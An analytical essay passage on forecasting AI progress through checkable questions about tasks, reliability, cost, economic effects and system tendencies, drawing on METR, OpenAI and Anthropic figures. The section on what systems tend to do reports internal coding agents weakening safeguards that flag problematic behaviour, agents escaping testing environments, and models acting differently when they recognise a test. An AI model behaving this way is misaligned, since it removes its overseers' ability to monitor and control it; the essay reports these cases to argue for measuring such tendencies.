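Language models do not fit the picture neatly, because one model can now write code, translate and answer medical questions. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later review of his own report, Drexler said these models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his abstract model still described the field quite well. It is clearer what "how smart is it?" refers to when one model performs many services than when separate programs do. But the model is still a product, and a company can run thousands of copies of it for thousands of different purposes.

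*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) goes further and compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses a vast amount of information about supply and demand, so buyers can act on the price without knowing the details. A large model similarly condenses what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers.

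On this view, the history of technology is a better guide to AI's effects than any measure of intelligence. Better printing presses helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, but nobody could have predicted either from how many pages a press printed in an hour. The effects of print also depended on editors, peer review and libel law, all of which people had to create.

Farrell and colleagues also claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and that making them bigger will not change this. That claim now looks weaker, because developers train models to pursue a task through hundreds of actions. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology* (2026), makes the narrower claim that it is a category error to see large models as *self-motivated* agents in the making. A model that works for hours on a task someone gave it does not refute that. The point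 about institutions holds whether or not models are agents, since laws and customs also shape what agents do.

### Evidence that ability and effects come apart

Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) gives the example of radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would soon read scans better than radiologists, and advised hospitals to stop training them. The Mayo Clinic has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%. This is partly because reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, so the case also shows how easily people mistake a narrow ability for a broad one.

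A more direct test is the forecast of AI progress up to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate. His predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong even in direction, as he has acknowledged. This is only one forecaster, but it is what we would expect if AI's abilities were easier to predict than their effects on society and did not determine those effects.

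Even so, ability and power are less separate than the argument suggests, because some abilities help a system get around the limits people set. Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend at taking control of software through known weaknesses, and the better a system is at that, the less its permissions restrain it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can choose to keep AI under supervision at any level of capability, and that businesses and regulators have good reasons to do so. But their confidence that the limits will hold rests partly on a forecast of ability, namely that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

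In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the second objection. They grant that intelligence is not one number, that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. They deny only that the bottlenecks will happen to stop AI near the human level. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much the bottlenecks will limit AI.

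### Coding agents as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to be gradual even if its abilities advance quickly, because companies need decades to absorb a general-purpose technology. A critic replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may be gradual only at first.

Coding agents, programs that write, run and correct software with little supervision, are a useful test. In the summer of 2025, AGI Friday mentioned new doubts about whether AI coding tools saved any time. Many programmers now hand whole tasks to an agent and review the result. By October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, although METR gives such estimates very little weight. Over those 15 months, a time horizon that doubled every four months would have grown about 13-fold without a jump.

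Steady improvement can change working habits abruptly if there is a point at which handing over a task starts to save time. Suppose a programmer has many tasks that would each take her an hour. Explaining one to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and if the agent fails, she does the task herself. The success rates in this table come from METR's equation with $\alpha = 1$.

| Month | Agent's time horizon | Success on a one-hour task | Average time if she delegates | Time saved by delegating |
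|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 20% | 68 minutes | −8 minutes |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 33% | 60 minutes | 0 |
| 8 | 1 hour | 50% | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 2 hours | 67% | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 16 | 4 hours | 80% | 32 minutes | 28 minutes |

A sensible programmer delegates no tasks of this kind before month 4 and all of them afterward. The number of tasks she delegates therefore jumps, while the time she saves starts at zero and grows slowly, even though both are measures of the same agent.

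Real tasks vary in length, which spreads the change out over time. If explaining and checking always take a third as long as doing the task, delegating saves time once the agent's horizon passes half the task's length. For tasks of 30 minutes to four hours, that threshold ranges from 15 minutes to two hours, a span of three doublings. The programmer would go from delegating none of her work to all of it in one year.

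The example supports the premises of the second objection, because the turning point depends on the 20 minutes of explaining and checking as well as on the agent. If that took 40 minutes, delegating would not be worthwhile until month 12. But the example also counts against the idea that the effects must be slow. "AGI is not a milestone" says in its subtitle that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. That may well be true of a single threshold for the whole economy, but it is not true of every line of work if programmers' habits changed roughly as the table describes.

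Narayanan and Kapoor's other statements fit the narrower claim. They write that useful products may arrive at vastly different times in different jobs. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system for thresholds in particular fields. They say crossing such a threshold is necessary, but not always sufficient, for a large effect.

AI agents are also unusually easy to adopt in software. A programmer can install one in minutes, run automatic tests on its work and undo its mistakes, often without asking anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. A similar gain in AI ability could change software in a year and leave air traffic control as it is for decades. Even if programmers suddenly change how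 they work, the amount of useful software they produce may not change as suddenly.

### Versions of the question that survive

It usually makes sense to ask whether one AI model is smarter than another, because changing how much each ability counts seldom changes which model ranks higher unless the two are close.

Asking when AI will be smarter than people makes sense once someone says which tasks count, and how much each one counts. Otherwise two forecasters can seem to disagree when they don't. One might say 2030, meaning that AI will be better at nine tasks in ten, while the other says 2045, meaning every task. They could still agree completely on what AI will be able to do in each year. Forecasters don't have to weight the tasks precisely, but they do have to say which tasks AI can still be worse at when they call it smarter than people.

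A forecast of ability also helps predict effects, as long as people treat it as one input, because it gives a rough idea of when an effect becomes possible. In the table, someone could have predicted month 4 in advance, but only by knowing both the trend in time horizons and the cost of checking. For a hospital, the forecaster would also need to know about liability, regulation and who pays.

Those other inputs matter most for benefits that need customers, trained staff and new laws, and less for crimes such as using AI to break into computers, because a criminal does not have to wait for an industry to reorganise. For harms of that kind, a forecast of ability is much closer to a forecast of effects, although the outcome still depends on how quickly defenders use the same tools.

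## Questions proposed in place of how smart

A question that replaces "how smart will AI become?" needs an answer that people can later check, and preferably past data to forecast from. The main proposed questions are which tasks AI will do, when it will transform society, what will happen to economic figures such as employment, and how AI systems will tend to behave.

### Tasks, reliability and cost

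Some of the most detailed data on real tasks come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. It estimates how often the agents finished a task with no human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These are OpenAI's estimates of how well its own products work.

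The rates differ widely by type of work. The next table gives three rates from OpenAI's report and two, for technical questions and for building environments, from an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
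| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Some of the spread could come from differences in task length. Broader categories hide much of the spread. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

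To settle a forecast about such rates, people have to agree on what counts as success. For a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If agents failed more often in those sessions, the published success rates are too high.

Companies also count differently. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Anthropic weights tasks by how long they take people. The 26% and the 46% measure different things, so a forecaster has to specify which measure will settle the forecast. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding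 Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI has given no date for its next update, so it may never be possible to settle a forecast that relies on its figures.

Past data support a forecast only weakly, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of inference coding, with no improvement at either. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of their work, their overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and its September report lists monitoring and technical help among the uses that grew most between January and August. Those two uses have the highest success rates in the table. But researchers also began to delegate harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

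Dhar and colleagues favour choosing a new representative sample of tasks for each evaluation, because a fixed test goes out of date. Real work supplies such a sample, but then each month's score comes from a different test. Tracking a fixed set of tasks alongside the changing one would help show whether scores rose because the models improved or because the work got easier.

The difference matters even for a forecast one year ahead. If the odds of success keep growing as they did from March to October, agents will complete 71% of two-to-four-hour tasks by May 2027 and 87% by December. If half of that growth, measured in log-odds, came from a shift in tasks, and that shift now stops, they will complete 59% by May and 71% by December.

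The required reliability matters even more. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and he had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. The time horizons that forecasters infer from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap arises because METR's times come from people new to the work. An expert can be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a gap of at least three- or fourfold.

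OpenAI's data are least informative about cost, because they don't include the cost of a completed task, which is what an employer would compare with a salary. At list prices, the median researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. EconoTimes notes that the increase could reflect more activity, more expensive models or changes in how the agents work.

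These success rates also don't measure how well a model chooses tasks, so a model could get much better at deciding what to work on without any change in them. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key ideas.

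### When AI will be transformative

Another proposal is to define a milestone by its effect on the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, called AI transformative if it brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition avoids arguments about whether a machine is really intelligent. It also covers a collection of narrow systems that together bring about such a change, even if none of them resembles a person.

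However, the examples still describe what AI can do. One of Karnofsky's is AI that can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, without help and at a similar cost to employing people. AI could fit that example even if laws or habits kept most of those people in their jobs.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone found that people used "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, and proposed three levels. Narrowly transformative AI changes one area of life, such as war or education, in a way that is practically irreversible. Transformative AI changes most of society in this way, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

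All these definitions are hard to apply while a change is happening. By the usual estimates, British output per person grew by well under 1% a year in the first decades of the industrial revolution, so someone who checked the figures each year could have missed the change. Historical data are also scarce, since there have been only two or three changes of the largest kind.

A threshold for economic growth is easier to check. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, requires only output statistics. But if the four-year doubling began in 2030, nobody could confirm it until 2034, when output had already doubled. The threshold also misses transformations that do not raise output, such as a war fought with AI weapons or a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. Karnofsky's definition includes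 these, so it better describes what people worry about, though the growth threshold is the better forecasting question.

### Revenue, prices and employment

Companies and governments already publish economic figures, often going back decades, and people care about jobs and wages for their own sake. These figures are among the easiest to use in a checkable forecast, but it is hard to draw conclusions about AI from them.

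Revenue can fall while AI becomes more useful. If the price of AI work drops by three quarters and customers buy three times as much, revenue falls by 25%. If they buy six times as much, revenue rises by 50%. Revenue can also grow because investors subsidise low prices, or because AI companies buy from each other.

AI can raise or lower employment. Suppose it doubles what each programmer can produce. A firm with 100 programmers needs only 75 if its customers want 50% more software, but 150 if lower prices lead them to want three times as much. The AI has the same ability in both cases. Interest rates, government budgets and earlier over-hiring also affect employment, and they can easily hide the effect of AI for several years.

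Productivity seems closer to ability, but it also lags. Time horizons rose from about one hour to five during 2025 and early 2026. Over roughly that period, METR's studies of programmers first found that AI tools slowed people down by about 20%, then found that they sped people up by about 20%, with many caveats. Few people would have predicted the initial slowdown from time horizons alone.

Another economic measure is what people would give up to keep a tool, which can also be a check on their claims about how much it helps. OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, giving up 40% of the team makes sense only if the agents raise the output of everyone who remains by at least two thirds.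 That gain is large but far smaller than the twelvefold one that Anthropic's employees reported, which would justify giving up more than 90% of the team. The two groups work at different companies, the trade was hypothetical, and people may value their colleagues for reasons besides output. Even so, the answers suggest that self-reported productivity is too high.

### What systems tend to do

The questions so far are about what AI can do or what happens when people use it. To judge safety, people also need to know how often a system will do the harmful things it is able to do. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A test of coding skill could have shown that the agents were able to change such software, but not that they would actually do it.

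One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but measuring a tendency means estimating how often the model does something, which takes many trials if the behaviour is rare. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. A company that gives it a million tasks a month could still see nearly 3,000 incidents a month. The tests must also resemble real use, which is hard to ensure if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

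Counts of incidents are easier to obtain than rates, but they depend on how much AI agents are used as well as how prone they are to misbehave. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, agents escaped testing environments. That count can't be converted into a rate without knowing how many times the agents ran. The amount of use also changes quickly. iXBT reports that the average time OpenAI's agents spent working rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. Even if the rate of misbehaviour per hour had halved over the same period, incidents would still have increased more than fivefold.

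Past data are a weaker guide to AI tendencies than to abilities. Developers rarely train a model to be less capable overall, so abilities usually keep improving. But they deliberately train models to behave differently, and a single round of training can make a tendency much better or worse. Forecasting a tendency therefore partly means forecasting how much care developers will take. Such a forecast leaves out how much harm each instance of the behaviour would do, which depends on the system's abilities and on what people let it control.

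### One question rewritten

The question "Will AI be smarter than scientists by 2030?" has no agreed answer, for the reasons critics give. The three questions below are replacements whose answers people could check.

| Question | How people would settle it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, will an AI system complete at least 80 of 100 one-week research tasks, without help and for less than a scientist's pay? | A panel draws tasks from real projects, and the scientists who set them mark the results without knowing who did the work | Choosing the problem, and projects that take months |
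| Will US employers have at least 20% fewer scientists in 2029 than in 2025? | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly estimates | Whether AI caused the change, and any gain in what scientists achieve |
| Will the authors of at least three of the ten advances on *Science* magazine's breakthrough list for 2029 credit an AI system with the central idea? | The authors' published statements | Ordinary research, and ideas whose human authors keep the credit |

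The first question comes closest to being about ability. OpenAI's success rates are relevant to it, but they come from one company and one field, and mostly concern tasks that take less than a day. Luck could also affect the result, since a system with a true success rate of 75% would succeed at least 80 times out of 100 about 15% of the time.

The employment question has the longest record but is the least closely tied to AI's ability. A cut in public research funding could make the answer "yes" even if AI had no effect. AI's success could also make the answer "no", because employers might hire more scientists if AI makes each one more valuable.

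The question about breakthroughs comes closest to capturing what many people mean by a brilliant scientist, but there is very little past data on it. It also shouldn't be settled until some time after results are published. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Fourteen others needed revision. Judging the results on the day of publication would have counted the withdrawn papers as successes.

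The answers could easily differ. If AI reliably carries out a week's work but people still choose every problem, the first answer is "yes" and the third is "no". If AI has occasional brilliant ideas but often fails at routine work, the answers are reversed. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI will be "smarter than scientists" can find out which of these questions they would answer differently, if any.

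Even together, the three questions don't cover everything in the original question. Someone who asked how smart AI will become may have wanted to know whether it could eventually run science without people, which needs many abilities at once over many years. The three questions also don't cover how an AI system tends to behave. A system could pass the first test and still invent data in one project out of fifty.

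### Where a summary index still helps

A single score is still a good way to rank AI models, including models that took different tests. New models can also get such a score soon after release, while data on how well they do real jobs take months to collect and may never become public.

An index can also show that the pace of progress has changed, when it is compared with its own past. The ECI goes back to 2023. OpenAI's task data begin only in January 2026, and the company changed its method before the November report, so those data cannot show whether progress in 2026 was unusual. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's public index since late 2024. The two use different benchmarks, so the difference does not show that OpenAI is moving faster than the industry. The 1.9-fold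 acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is better evidence of a change because it comes from comparing two periods on one company's index.

The index does not show what caused the change. METR thinks AI assistance caused most of it, while Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. To decide between these explanations, researchers need records of who did which work and what resources they had.

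An index score also doesn't translate directly into a forecast of real work. Naam says that among the models METR tested, about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double about every four months, much faster than the growth he found on real tasks at OpenAI. A forecaster can use the index to notice a change, then check success rates for a particular job before predicting what AI will do there.
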